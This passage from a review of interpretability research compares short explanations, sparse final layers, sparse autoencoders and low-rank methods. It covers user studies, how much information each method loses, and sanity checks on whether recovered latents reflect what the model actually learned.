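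Length is only part of the explanation, however. In Treviso and Martins's experiment, people guessed 88% of a classifier's decisions on film reviews from five words. The two studies used different reviews and models, so the 40% figure may not apply elsewhere, and a better selector might lower it. The model was right about all 100 reviews, so the study couldn't test whether a rationale helps people notice a wrong prediction.

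### Predicting a model and catching its mistakes

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested how well people notice mistakes, though with apartment prices instead of text. Its four experiments involved 3,800 people. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment and the same predicted prices. The experiments varied whether the model used two of the facts or all eight, and whether people could see the weight it gave to each.

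People who saw a model with two weights predicted its output best, and those who saw eight weights predicted it worst. But people did not follow the simpler model's predictions more closely, even though doing so would have improved their own estimates.

Seeing the model's weights did not help people catch its mistakes either. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it greatly overpriced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see the weights corrected this error less than people who could not. The researchers suspected that the extra detail distracted people from the odd layout. When people saw a message that the apartment was unusual, the difference essentially disappeared.

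*Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020) also suggests that shorter explanations have limited benefits. It found no evidence that the number of features shown affects people's ability to recognise the more accurate model.

Longer explanations can still take more effort. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2018), Lage, Chen and colleagues gave people rules of two, five or ten lines for recommending meals to an alien, so that prior knowledge would not help. Each extra line added about one second to the response time and made the rules feel harder to use, but had no clear effect on accuracy. Each new intermediate concept, which people had to work out from several observations before applying a rule, added about six seconds. People were also slower and less accurate when asked whether a changed input would change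 the answer than when asked to predict the answer.

### Five features in the final layer

A text classifier built on BERT typically ends with a linear layer, which multiplies hundreds of features by weights and adds them up. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, replaced this layer with a sparse one and left the features unchanged. For a numerical target, the method minimises

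(1/2N)‖Xβ + β₀ − y‖² + λ( ½(1 − α)‖β‖² + α‖β‖₁ )

where X holds the features of N texts, y the correct answers, β the weights and β₀ a constant. The setting α balances the L1 penalty against a squared penalty, which shrinks weights without setting them to zero. Classification uses the same penalty with a different error term.

The next table shows the accuracy of ordinary and sparse layers, first using all their features and then using only the five with the largest weights. Guessing would give 50%.

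| Task | Ordinary, all | Ordinary, top five | Sparse, all | Sparse, top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentiment | 91.5 | 53.1 | 90.4 | 90.4 |
| Toxic comments | 83.3 | 55.4 | 82.5 | 82.3 |
| Obscene comments | 80.4 | 50.0 | 77.3 | 72.4 |
| Insults | 72.7 | 50.0 | 77.1 | 75.8 |

Reading only the top five features of an ordinary layer would reveal very little about its decisions, whereas the top five features of a sparse layer account for nearly all of its accuracy.

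Wong and colleagues tested whether people could use such a list, but only for image classifiers. Annotators saw visualisations of five features that a model used to recognise a class, along with their weights, but not the name of the class. They then chose which of three photographs the model would match most strongly to that class. They were right 63% of the time for the sparse layer and 36% for the ordinary one, compared with 33% for guessing. Sparsity helped a lot here, but the benefit may not carry over to text features, which are harder to show in a picture.

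For text, the best evidence is a flaw that the researchers found in a toxicity classifier, which its developers had retrained to stop treating mentions of religion, nationality or sexuality as signs of toxicity. In the sparse version, such words made up 43% of the words associated with features for *non-toxic* comments. Adding "christianity" to the end of toxic comments made the sparse version call them non-toxic 74.4% of the time. The same edit worked on the original classifier 62.2% of the time, so the sparse version had revealed a problem that the original shared.

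### Dimensions that come with a name

Even a short list is hard to use if its entries have no labels. *Word Equations* (Templeton, 2020) avoids this problem by using ordinary words as the dictionary. The method uses the same L1 objective as other sparse codes, but its directions are the existing vectors of 3,000 chosen words, plus 11 directions for grammatical properties such as tense. The code for "carbon", for example, includes 0.79 times "nitrogen", 0.3 times "fossil" and 0.073 times "greenhouse". Words have about 20 non-zero coefficients on average.

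In a word intrusion test, people found the intruder 31% of the time with the original vectors, 77% with the method of Faruqui and colleagues, and 80% with Templeton's vectors. Showing the dimension's label as a hint raised the last figure to 84%, a small but statistically significant gain (p = .040). The hint can clearly make the test easier, as in one question where the hint was "ant" and the choices were "beetle", "insect", "devote", "bee" and "ants".

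Labels can also mislead. A sentiment classifier trained on these codes treated the dimension labelled "shall" as a sign of a positive film review, which makes little sense from the label alone. The words with the highest values on that dimension were "henceforth", "herein", "hereafter", "thereof" and "hereby", so it probably represents a formal, old-fashioned tone.

### The few user studies of sparse autoencoders

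Very few studies have tested SAE explanations on people, and those from 2025 and 2026 are small. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) adapted the intrusion test to whole passages. Judges saw four passages that activate a latent and one that doesn't, and had to pick out the one that doesn't without a description of the latent. Across 56 latents from a small language model, accuracy averaged 65%, where guessing would give 20%. Accuracy was 78% when the passages activated the latent most strongly. For about one latent in seven, it was below 30%. The judges were the two researchers themselves, so people without their experience might do worse.

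Other studies use people mainly to check an automatic method. In *SAEExplainer*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave three annotators written descriptions of 50 latents and asked which of two similar texts would activate each one. Guessing would give 25 correct answers. The annotators averaged 43.67 with the best method's descriptions and 31.67 with those from an earlier method, Activation Oracles, so the quality of the description made a large difference for the same latents. *C²R* (2026) had three annotators judge 30 latents at five levels of sparsity, but used the results to validate a language model judge, not to find the level that people understood best.

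*Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) used a more realistic task. Five PhD students spent 30 minutes using an SAE to investigate a news classifier. The tool could rank latents by how often the classifier misclassified the articles that activated them. The students liked the tool but often wanted to see the whole article instead of a few words around the most active token. They couldn't always tell from a snippet whether the classifier or the article's label was wrong. Some also doubted the SAE's quality because they couldn't interpret certain latents or reproduce their behaviour with new text. The study had no comparison group, so it doesn't show whether the SAE helped the students understand the classifier better than another tool would have.

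### When a language model replaces the reader

An SAE can have millions of latents, so researchers usually score them with language models. In the simulation method used by Cunningham and colleagues, a language model writes a description of a latent, and a judge model uses it to predict how strongly the latent activates at each token. Detection is simpler because the judge only has to identify which texts contain an activation. In fuzzing, the judge decides whether the highlighted tokens are the ones that activate the latent.

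*SAEBench* (2025), a widely used set of SAE tests, uses a form of detection. The judge sees 14 texts for each latent. Ten are random, two contain the latent's strongest activations, and two come from a sample that favours strong activations. The score is the accuracy of the judge's predictions. If a latent is inactive in all ten random texts, a judge that always answered "inactive" would still score 71%.

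These scores can agree well with people's judgements. In the study by Paulo and Belrose, the correlation between human and Claude Sonnet 3.5 scores on the intrusion test was 0.84. But that test required no written description. When a score depends on a description, it also depends on how the researchers obtained that description.

van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, measured this effect by changing the source of the texts, the random sample, the model that wrote the descriptions and the wording of the descriptions. Together, these choices affected scores more than the design of the SAE did. For simulation scores on the small model Pythia-160M, the random sample alone accounted for 59% of the variation, while SAE design accounted for less than 7%. Average scores were fairly stable, but the ten highest-scoring latents in one sample overlapped with those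 in another about as little as expected by chance. This makes it risky to pick out individual latents by their scores, or to conclude from a small difference that one SAE is easier to understand.

In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) point out that a wrong description can also get a perfect score. Suppose a latent responds to both Socrates and Los Angeles, but the description mentions only Socrates. If neither appears in a random set of test texts, the judge correctly predicts that the latent won't activate on any of them. Zhang and Wang instead show the judge three texts, with low, medium and high activation, and ask it to rank them. Guessing would give the right order one time in six.

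They also object to counting every latent equally. They measure a latent's dominance, which is its share of the total activation on a token, averaged over tokens. If three active latents have values of 6, 3 and 1, their shares are 60%, 30% and 10%. Across more than 600 SAEs, the judge ranked the texts correctly 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of latents and 64.1% for the rest. The gap was small, and not significant for two of the seven SAE designs, but a misleading description does more harm when the latent contributes more to the code.

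Dominant latents were also more likely to have near-duplicates. In one SAE, one latent was active on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose", but their dictionary directions were similar, and adding either one to the activations had almost the same effect on the model's predictions. A score based on when a latent is active can't detect this similarity, so the two latents' descriptions could both earn high scores while suggesting separate functions.

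Another automatic test measures whether an explanation helps a language model, standing in for a person, predict a classifier's decisions. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, found that the explanations made little difference. They balanced the test so that the classifier was wrong on half the texts, so always giving the true answer would score 50%. On several datasets, the language model scored above 70% without any explanation or example of the classifier's behaviour, apparently because it made many of the same mistakes as the classifier.

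For a classifier that identifies dentists, physicians and surgeons from their biographies, one method described the concept behind "dentist" with words such as "teeth" and "dentistry", and another with "professor" and "faculty". Both methods led to the same average score of 71.2%. Explanations helped most on harder tasks, such as distinguishing anger from annoyance. When the class names were hidden, an explanation could score well simply by revealing them.

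Shorter explanations do not necessarily do better in such tests. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), a language model predicted another model's answers better when shown the most influential sentence than when shown individual words.

### Where shorter explanations help

People can agree on which explanation is simpler without agreeing on which makes more sense. In *Simplicity is not as simple as you think* (2025), Sinha, Mickus and colleagues showed three annotators pairs of explanations that weighted each word in a sentence. The annotators' choices of the simpler explanation correlated with one another at 0.84 to 0.92, but their choices of the more sensible one at only 0.23 to 0.32. Choosing an explanation as simpler correlated at only 0.27 with choosing it as more sensible.

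Short explanations most clearly help people predict what a model will do, provided they include most of what determines the output. Two visible weights met this condition for apartment prices, as did a few features in a sparse final layer. For film reviews, showing 10% of the words was too little, and the benefit of showing more levelled off near 40%. There is much less evidence that short explanations help people notice a model's mistakes, which may require details that such explanations leave out. Existing user studies of sparse autoencoders are too small to show how many active latents a person can use before adding more stops helping.

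## How much information is lost, and which information?

Any explanation short enough to read leaves something out. Relying on a rationale lowers accuracy, and training a model to be sparse weakens its predictions or requires more computation. A sparse code or a subspace only describes an activation, so the harm from leaving out part of the activation depends on how the model would have used that part.

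### Sentences rebuilt from fifteen numbers

The loss is easy to see in an early study of sparse sentence embeddings because its models output text. In *Learning and Evaluating Sparse Interpretable Sentence Embeddings*, Trifonov, Ganea and colleagues (2018) trained autoencoders to compress a sentence into a vector and then reconstruct the sentence from it. They made the vectors sparse either by fitting a sparse code to the vectors of a trained dense autoencoder or by training an autoencoder that keeps only the k largest values in each vector.

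On image captions with k = 15, the second method often kept the grammar and general topic but lost the details. A caption about two cars on a sidewalk became "two buses parked on the curb", and one about an open box containing four cucumbers became "an open box makes delicious doughnuts".

In return, sparsity made the dimensions somewhat more coherent. Trifonov and colleagues took the ten sentences with the highest values on each dimension and measured how similar their words were. Random pairs of captions scored −3.12 and dense vectors −3.00. Sparse vectors scored −2.86 with k = 15 but −3.02 with k = 100, so mild sparsity gave no benefit. Even −2.86 is just short of the range of −2.8 to −2.2 where they usually found related subjects and objects.

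They also trained models on film dialogue and used the vectors for other tasks. The table's first three rows show accuracy in per cent, and the last shows correlation with human ratings.

| Task | Dense | Sparse in training, k = 15 | Sparse afterwards, k = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentiment | 60.6 | 62.2 | 57.3 |
| Type of question | 77.6 | 76.8 | 70.2 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 75.5 | 72.5 | 59.7 |
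| Similarity of two sentences | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.16 |

The effect on performance varied greatly between tasks. Sentiment classification improved slightly, while agreement with human judgments of similarity fell by almost half. On all 11 tasks, building sparsity into training gave better results than adding it afterwards, even though the codes fitted afterwards generally reproduced the sentences more accurately.

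### When 99.96% is a poor score

Studies of sparse autoencoders often report explained variance, which weights each direction by its size. In many language models, one direction is enormous because a few coordinates take extreme values at a few tokens. These tokens are often the first in a text, and attention heads attend to them by default. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) shows how much these extreme values can distort the score.

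They trained SAEs with 64 active latents on ten models. In the middle layer of Qwen-2.5-7B, a single direction held 99.89% of the variance. The SAE reconstructed that direction almost perfectly but left 33% of the remaining variance unexplained. The total unexplained share was therefore

0.9989 × (almost 0) + 0.0011 × 0.33 ≈ 0.0004

which gives an explained variance of 99.96%. The model does need the large direction, but one number per token is enough to describe it.

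Some published SAEs largely avoid this problem. In Qwen Scope, a public collection for Qwen models, the unexplained share outside the largest direction was typically about 99 times the total unexplained share. After Delisle and Tan excluded the roughly 0.8% of activations with extreme lengths, the two shares were almost equal.

### Measuring the cost in predictions

A better test replaces the activations at one layer with their reconstructions, lets the model continue, and measures how much worse it predicts the text:

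rise in loss = loss with the reconstruction − original loss

The loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct next token. Delisle and Tan measured the rise in loss for nine models on Wikipedia text. The table shows five of the models.

| Model | Variance unexplained, total | Variance unexplained outside the largest direction | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
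| GPT-2 | 0.4% | 14% | 0.081 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.7% | 22% | 0.080 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.8% | 26% | 0.089 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1.3% | 28% | 0.238 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.04% | 33% | 0.115 |

The SAE for Gemma caused the smallest rise in loss, even though it looks the worst when judged by total variance. The one for Qwen looks the best by that measure but caused the second-largest rise. The share outside the largest direction matches the losses better, though still imperfectly. A rise of 0.08 means the correct token gets about 8% less probability, and a rise of 0.238 means it gets 21% less.

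These were small SAEs, trained on 5 million tokens, so larger ones should lose less. In a separate test on GPT-2, doubling the dictionary size reduced the unexplained share outside the largest direction from 14.9% to 13.1%, while doubling the number of active latents instead reduced it to 11.3%.

Delisle and Tan also removed the largest direction before training and added it back to the finished reconstruction. For Qwen, this reduced the rise in loss from 0.115 to 0.065. On unusually long activations, the original SAE had used about 63 of its 64 active latents for that one direction. In the other models, the rise in loss shrank by at most 11%.

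Many studies report a scaled version of the test. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) defines it as

loss recovered = (loss with zeros − loss with the reconstruction) / (loss with zeros − original loss)

where "zeros" means replacing the whole activation with zeros. A score of 1 is perfect, and a score of 0 is no better than deleting the activation. Deleting the running sum between layers does enormous damage, so a high score there is easy to get. Suppose the original loss is 3, zeros raise it to 12 and the reconstruction raises it to 3.2. The score is 8.8/9, or 98%. For the output of one attention module, zeros might raise the loss only to 3.1 and the reconstruction to 3.02. That score is 0.08/0.1, or 80%, although the reconstruction did a tenth of the harm.

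This may explain why two recent collections of SAEs appear to disagree. In *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), SAEs on the running sum raised loss more than those on attention or feed-forward outputs, though explained variance was about the same for all three. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of its original performance the model recovered, and found that recovery was lowest for SAEs on attention outputs.

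Both studies show why explained variance can't replace the prediction test. In the Qwen3 models that He and colleagues studied, raising the target number of active latents from 80 to 160 hardly changed explained variance but generally improved the model's predictions. For the running sum and the feed-forward outputs, recovery dropped sharply around layers 2 to 4 of the smallest model, while explained variance stayed fairly high. McDougall and colleagues also found that allowing more active latents improved predictions in a 1-billion-parameter model without much effect on automatic explanation scores. If those scores are a fair guide to readability, the strictest sparsity lost information without making the latents much more readable.

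### What the remainder contains

*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found a great deal of structure in the part of the activation that SAEs fail to reconstruct, so losing it may matter more than losing random noise would. A linear map applied to the original activation could predict a large fraction of this error. Missing features would produce errors of this kind. For example, if an SAE has no latent for a direction v, and v is at right angles to every direction in its dictionary, the error includes the activation's whole component along v, which a linear map can compute exactly.

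The rest of the error is non-linear. Larger dictionaries reduce the total error, but the trend levels off above zero, so adding latents may never remove all of it. Small and large SAEs tend to reconstruct the same tokens badly. The paper reports some success in reducing the non-linear error with SAEs trained on earlier components of the model.

The training text affects what information an SAE loses. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) trained SAEs for Gemma-2-9B on clinical text and compared them with general-purpose ones. The specialised SAEs left a smaller error, and less of it was linear. The general-purpose SAEs had apparently missed medical features that the same kind of SAE could represent. This is a serious limitation for anyone using a general SAE in a specialist field, since the user will not see a feature that has no latent. *Gemma Scope 2* still lists how much SAEs miss, and how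 much this matters in practice, as an open problem.

### Losses from a weak encoder

Some of the error comes from the encoder rather than the dictionary. An SAE computes each code in a single step, which is fast but may not find the best code its dictionary allows. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill and Klindt, 2024) calls this difference the amortisation gap.

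The earlier example with three colours in two dimensions has such a gap. Measuring the vector for red plus green gave both colours at half strength, or the code (0.5, 0.5, 0). Searching for the smallest non-negative code that rebuilds the vector exactly finds the correct code, (1, 1, 0).

Adjusting the encoder's weights cannot fix this for every combination. The red latent should have the value 1 when red appears alone, with green, or with blue, so adding either of the other colours must not change its value. But green and blue together span the whole plane, so the latent could only meet this condition if it had the same value for every activation, and it would then also be active when red is absent. O'Neill and Klindt prove a similar general result for cases where compressed sensing guarantees that a better method can recover the code.

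They also compared encoders on GPT-2 activations, each with about 40 active latents. Adding a hidden layer to the encoder reduced the unexplained variance from 6.2% to 5.1%. Automatic explanation scores for 200 latents from each network were similar, so the stronger encoder did not make the latents harder to describe. However, each network learned its own dictionary, so some of the improvement could have come from better directions. The SAE also used an L1 penalty, so part of its error may have been shrinkage. The result does not resolve Bricken and colleagues' worry that a stronger encoder may find features the language model cannot use.

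### Counting the bits

L0 counts the active latents but ignores the size of the dictionary. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose measuring how many bits it would take to send the code to someone who already has the dictionary. For each active latent, the sender has to transmit its value and its position in the dictionary, so the length is at most about

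L0 × (B + log₂ D)

where B is the number of bits per value and D is the number of latents. A published SAE for GPT-2 has 25,000 latents, of which 65 are active on average. With 7 bits per value, its code takes 65 × (7 + 14.6), or about 1,405 bits per token. Sending all 768 numbers in the activation at the same precision takes 5,376 bits.

At the other extreme, an unlimited dictionary could have one latent for every possible text of 128 tokens. Specifying the one active latent takes about 1,999 bits, for a total of 2,006. (Ayonrinde and colleagues give 13,993, apparently because they multiplied the two terms instead of adding them.) The sparsest code is therefore longer than the ordinary SAE's, even without counting its impossibly large dictionary. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the ordinary SAE keeps only 93% of the variance, while the other two codes lose nothing.

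The same problem can arise with only two features. Suppose features A and B are each present in 20% of texts. One dictionary has a latent for each. Another has three latents, for "A only", "B only" and "both", so at most one is active at a time. Both reconstruct the activations perfectly. If a latent is active with probability p, it takes an average of

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits to send whether it is on or off.

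| How often A and B occur together | Dictionary | Average L0 | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% of texts (independent) | Two latents | 0.40 | 1.44 |
| 4% of texts (independent) | Three latents | 0.36 | 1.51 |
| 18% of texts | Two latents | 0.40 | 1.44 |
| 18% of texts | Three latents | 0.22 | 0.96 |

The dictionary with a third latent for the combination of features is always sparser, but its description is longer when the features are independent. Minimising L0 would add that latent anyway, which is one way to get needless feature splitting. When the features nearly always occur together, the extra latent shortens the description and is worth having.

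The calculation adds up the bits for each latent separately. Ayonrinde and colleagues justify this by arguing that a person also needs to understand each latent without checking all the others. They tested the idea on images of handwritten digits, comparing SAEs with equal reconstruction error. Very sparse codes had latents that looked like whole digits from the dataset, and dense codes had latents for small fragments. The code with the shortest description had latents for pen strokes, which can appear in several digits. The result is encouraging, but digits are much simpler than text.

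Description length also affects comparisons between sparsity and low rank, because a sparse code must record which latents are active as well as their values. Delisle and Tan compared methods that used 64 coefficients per token, measuring the variance outside the largest direction. For Llama-3.1-8B, PCA left 69% of that variance unexplained and the SAE left 25%. But the SAE has 16,384 latents, so the position of each active one takes 14 bits. At 7 bits per value, the SAE's code takes 1,344 bits per token. PCA needs no positions because it always uses the same directions, so even with an extra bit for the sign of each value, it could send 168 coefficients in the same number of bits. Comparing the two at 64 coefficients therefore favours the SAE.

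### Cutting a map down or training it small

The way a researcher imposes low rank can matter as much as the rank. Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, studied lenses, which read a hidden state from partway through a model and show what next token it points to. A trained lens first translates the hidden state h into the form that the model's final layer expects:

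h′ = h + Mh + b

The model's own output layer then turns h′ into probabilities. Training adjusts the matrix M and the vector b to minimise the KL divergence between these probabilities and the model's final prediction. For GPT-2, M is 768 × 768, and in a low-rank lens it is the product of two thin matrices. The hidden state still passes through in full, so the low rank limits only the correction to it.

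Pettyjohn and colleagues trained a lens without a rank limit, then replaced M with its best rank-64 approximation. This kept only 59% of the energy in M and raised the final-layer divergence by 54%. A lens trained at rank 64 from the beginning came within 7% of the full-rank lens, a gap smaller than the variation between full-rank lenses trained from different random starts.

For example, suppose M multiplies the first coordinate by 3 and leaves the second unchanged. The closest rank-1 matrix keeps the first coordinate and discards the second, which preserves 90% of the energy in M. But if a typical hidden state is (1, 10), the correct output is (3, 10), and the approximation gives (3, 0), an error of 10. Keeping the second coordinate instead gives (0, 10), an error of 3. The singular value decomposition finds the closest matrix regardless of which inputs it will receive. Training a low-rank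 matrix takes those inputs into account, and can also ignore differences that don't affect the predicted probabilities.

The low-rank lens still loses some information. Averaged over all 12 layers, its divergence was about 10% higher than the full-rank lens's, and the two lenses agreed on the most likely token only 70% of the time. In the first layer, they agreed 57% of the time. The lenses could therefore give different results for the most likely token in an early layer, even though their average divergences are similar.

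### Twenty directions or hundreds

Paris and Finn (2026), in *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity*, compared the two ways of choosing directions more directly. They used word vectors from language models to predict brain activity in people listening to stories or watching a film, and wanted to know how many directions in the vectors the predictions needed.

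Their method, reduced-rank regression, starts with an ordinary linear prediction of the recordings from the full word vectors. It then finds the k patterns that account for most of the variation in the *predicted* activity and traces them back to k directions in the word vectors. PCA chooses its directions without using the recordings. For both methods, Paris and Finn fitted a new prediction from the k directions and tested it on held-out recordings.

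To predict brain recordings from nine people listening to a 30-minute podcast, reduced-rank regression needed an average of about 20 directions to come within 1% of its best performance. PCA generally needed hundreds. The small subspace often predicted slightly better than the full vectors, probably because it left out directions that only added noise. It also worked for people whose recordings were not used to choose it, so it was not just fitted to individual brains, but it transferred less well to other datasets.

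The figure of 20 applies to these recordings. The brain and the model may share more directions, because recordings are noisy and some shared directions may be too weak to detect in half an hour of speech. But the same limit applied to PCA, so it does not explain the gap between the methods. As with DENSIFIER's single direction for sentiment, most of the variance in the vectors was irrelevant to the task.

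The information lost under a constraint therefore depends on the objective used to choose what to keep, as well as on the number of directions or active latents. A subspace chosen for brain activity could be useless for detecting sentiment. Researchers can likewise change what an SAE is trained to preserve. For some of the SAEs in *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall and colleagues added a final training stage that penalises both reconstruction error and changes in the language model's predictions.

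## Do the recovered parts belong to the model?

A latent can be easy to name and useful for rebuilding activations even if the model computes with something else. Researchers check for this by planting known features in artificial data, replacing parts of the method or the model with random numbers, retraining from a different starting point, and editing units to see how the model responds.

### Searching for planted features

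In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 features, each a random direction in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. Each SAE also had 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active at a time, so wrong settings could not explain a failure. In one version of the data, all features were equally common. In the other, the most common appeared in about 6% of samples and the rarest in about three in a million, a skew meant to resemble real activations. The table shows how many of the planted features had a close match in the SAE's dictionary.

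| SAE design | Equally common features | Skewed frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK | 0.1% (3 of 3,200) | 7–9% |
| JumpReLU | Almost none | 7–9% |
| Matryoshka | Almost none | 7–9% |

With skewed frequencies, all four designs explained 71% of the variance, so this measure did not reflect that TopK had found about five times as many features as the others. The SAEs recovered almost only the common features. At these frequencies, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all occurrences, so an SAE can miss most features and still reconstruct the data fairly well. With equal frequencies, the three failing designs explained about 67% of the variance with almost no correct directions, probably because 3,200 directions are packed so densely into a 100-dimensional space that some combination of 20 comes fairly close to any activation.

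Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK did better because it limits the number of active latents for each input, which leaves less room for alternative codes. But in the test that Lamsiyah and colleagues describe, TopK's recovery fell sharply when that number was wrong.

The outcome of a planted-feature test also depends on how researchers plant the features. In *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery*, Xiao and Wilson (2026) studied how a model's output layer amplifies some directions more than others, in their case by up to 100 times. When they planted features before this scaling, SAEs trained on the unscaled data matched them with an average similarity of 0.84, against 0.50 for SAEs trained on the scaled data. When they planted features after the scaling, the order reversed, with 0.48 for the unscaled data and 0.84 for the scaled data. Nobody knows which coordinates a real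 model's features originate in.

### Autoencoders with random parts

For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues compared trained SAEs with three partly random versions:

- The frozen decoder keeps its random dictionary directions, and only the encoder learns.
- The frozen encoder always measures the activation along the same random directions, so training adjusts only the thresholds and the dictionary.
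- The soft-frozen decoder can learn, but each dictionary direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start.

If the usual tests detect real features, a trained SAE should easily beat all three. The next table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active latents, trained on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B.

| Measure | Trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
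|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Probing with one latent | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Editing facts | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

Probing measures how accurately a classifier can detect a property, such as sentiment, from a single latent, where guessing gives 0.50. The soft-frozen version scored about 0.87 for readability under the detection method, and the trained SAE scored 0.90.

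The partly random versions came surprisingly close to the trained SAEs, but no single version did so on every measure. Among them, the frozen decoder did best on probing, and the soft-frozen decoder did best on reconstruction, editing and readability. Across two models and three layers, the trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing.

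The soft-frozen version is also less random than its name suggests, because its latents can move partway toward a real feature, even though Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given feature has essentially no chance of lying within any latent's permitted range. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its random start can be 0.8 times that start plus 0.6 times a learned direction, so it can reach a similarity of 0.6 with a real feature. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The version with a frozen decoder learns too, because its trained encoder determines when each latent is active, which is what probing measures. When the encoder was random instead, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7 for readability.

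The editing test also has a weakness. It transfers latent values from one word to another, for example from "Tokyo" to "Paris", and checks whether the model then places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there. The score averages how well the edit makes the intended change and how well it preserves everything else, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. In a later layer of Gemma and a middle layer of Llama-3-8B, every BatchTopK version, including the trained one, scored between 0.48 and 0.53. One partly random SAE for Llama explained none of the variance, and its probing accuracy was at chance, yet it still scored 0.485 for editing. We therefore can't learn much about SAEs from the similar scores in those layers.

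This supports Korznikov and colleagues' conclusion that the usual measures can't show that an SAE has found real features. They describe their findings as a criticism of the evaluation methods, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". They recommend training the three partly random versions alongside any new design and reporting the gap on each measure.

### Readable latents in untrained models

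Another control randomises the language model instead of the SAE. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights of Pythia models with random numbers that had the same mean and variance, then trained SAEs on the activations. The SAE latents often got automatic readability scores similar to those from the trained models, even though the randomised models had learned nothing about language. The gap in scores narrowed as model size increased, up to 6.9 billion parameters.

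The likely explanation is that the text already has sparse structure, which random weights can preserve. If an input is Dz, where z is a sparse code, multiplying it by a random matrix W gives

W(Dz) = (WD)z

The code stays the same even though the directions change, so an SAE can still find a latent that responds to a particular word. As a control, Heap and colleagues also gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared. This removed the link between words and activations, and readability scores fell to near chance.

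In the trained models, a typical latent's strongest activations were spread over more distinct tokens in later layers than in earlier ones, while latents in the untrained models mostly kept responding to one or a few tokens. Heap and colleagues conclude only that a high average readability score doesn't show that SAEs find anything beyond what is in an untrained model. For example, a latent for the word "carrot" could be perfectly readable without revealing anything the model learned.

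### Different latents from a different start

If an SAE found the model's own features, training it again should give the same ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They paired the latents of two SAEs one to one and counted a pair as shared if both the encoder and decoder directions had a similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of 32,768 latents were shared for Pythia-160M, and 30% of about 131,000 for Llama 3 8B. Even when they compared nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE appeared in none of the others.

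Many of the unshared latents were readable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description predicted its activation with 87% accuracy, but the latent matched to it in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way to divide the activations rather than a complete list of the features the model uses.

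A larger experiment suggests that the unshared latents are not just noise. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. About 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, while about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. This overlap was larger than in the earlier study, but the two studies used different models and dictionary sizes, and the larger one required only the decoder directions to match.

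Removing the stable latents damaged reconstruction and next-token prediction far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Unstable latents activated less often and more often responded to spelling or punctuation. Their descriptions mentioned substrings 39% of the time, compared with 11% for stable latents.

The unstable latents changed from run to run, but they spanned much the same subspace each time. Low-rank methods have a similar problem, because the data determine a subspace but not its axes. To show how this could happen in an SAE, Gerasimov and colleagues planted 80 features in random directions and another 20 in a single plane. Latents for the 80 reappeared in nearly every run, but latents for the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time because each SAE divided the plane differently.

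In GPT-2, however, the unstable latents spanned a subspace with an effective size of about 450 to 500 of the 768 dimensions. That is smaller than the subspace for stable latents, at about 615, but still much too large for a person to treat as one unit. Gerasimov and colleagues also acknowledge that there may be other causes.

SAEs trained with an L1 penalty were much more consistent. At about 62 active latents, only 0.3% of their latents were unstable, but they explained 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for TopK SAEs with 64 active latents. Combining latents from several SAEs may avoid this trade-off. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents, kept those that reappeared most often and briefly trained the result, which gave a more stable dictionary with almost the original explained variance.

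Stability also distinguished a trained model from a random one, which readability scores failed to do. When the researchers repeated the experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights, most latents no longer reappeared across runs, although their descriptions could still score highly. But a latent that reappears in every run could still be wrong if the training objective favours the same mistake each time.

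### How "short" loses its first letter

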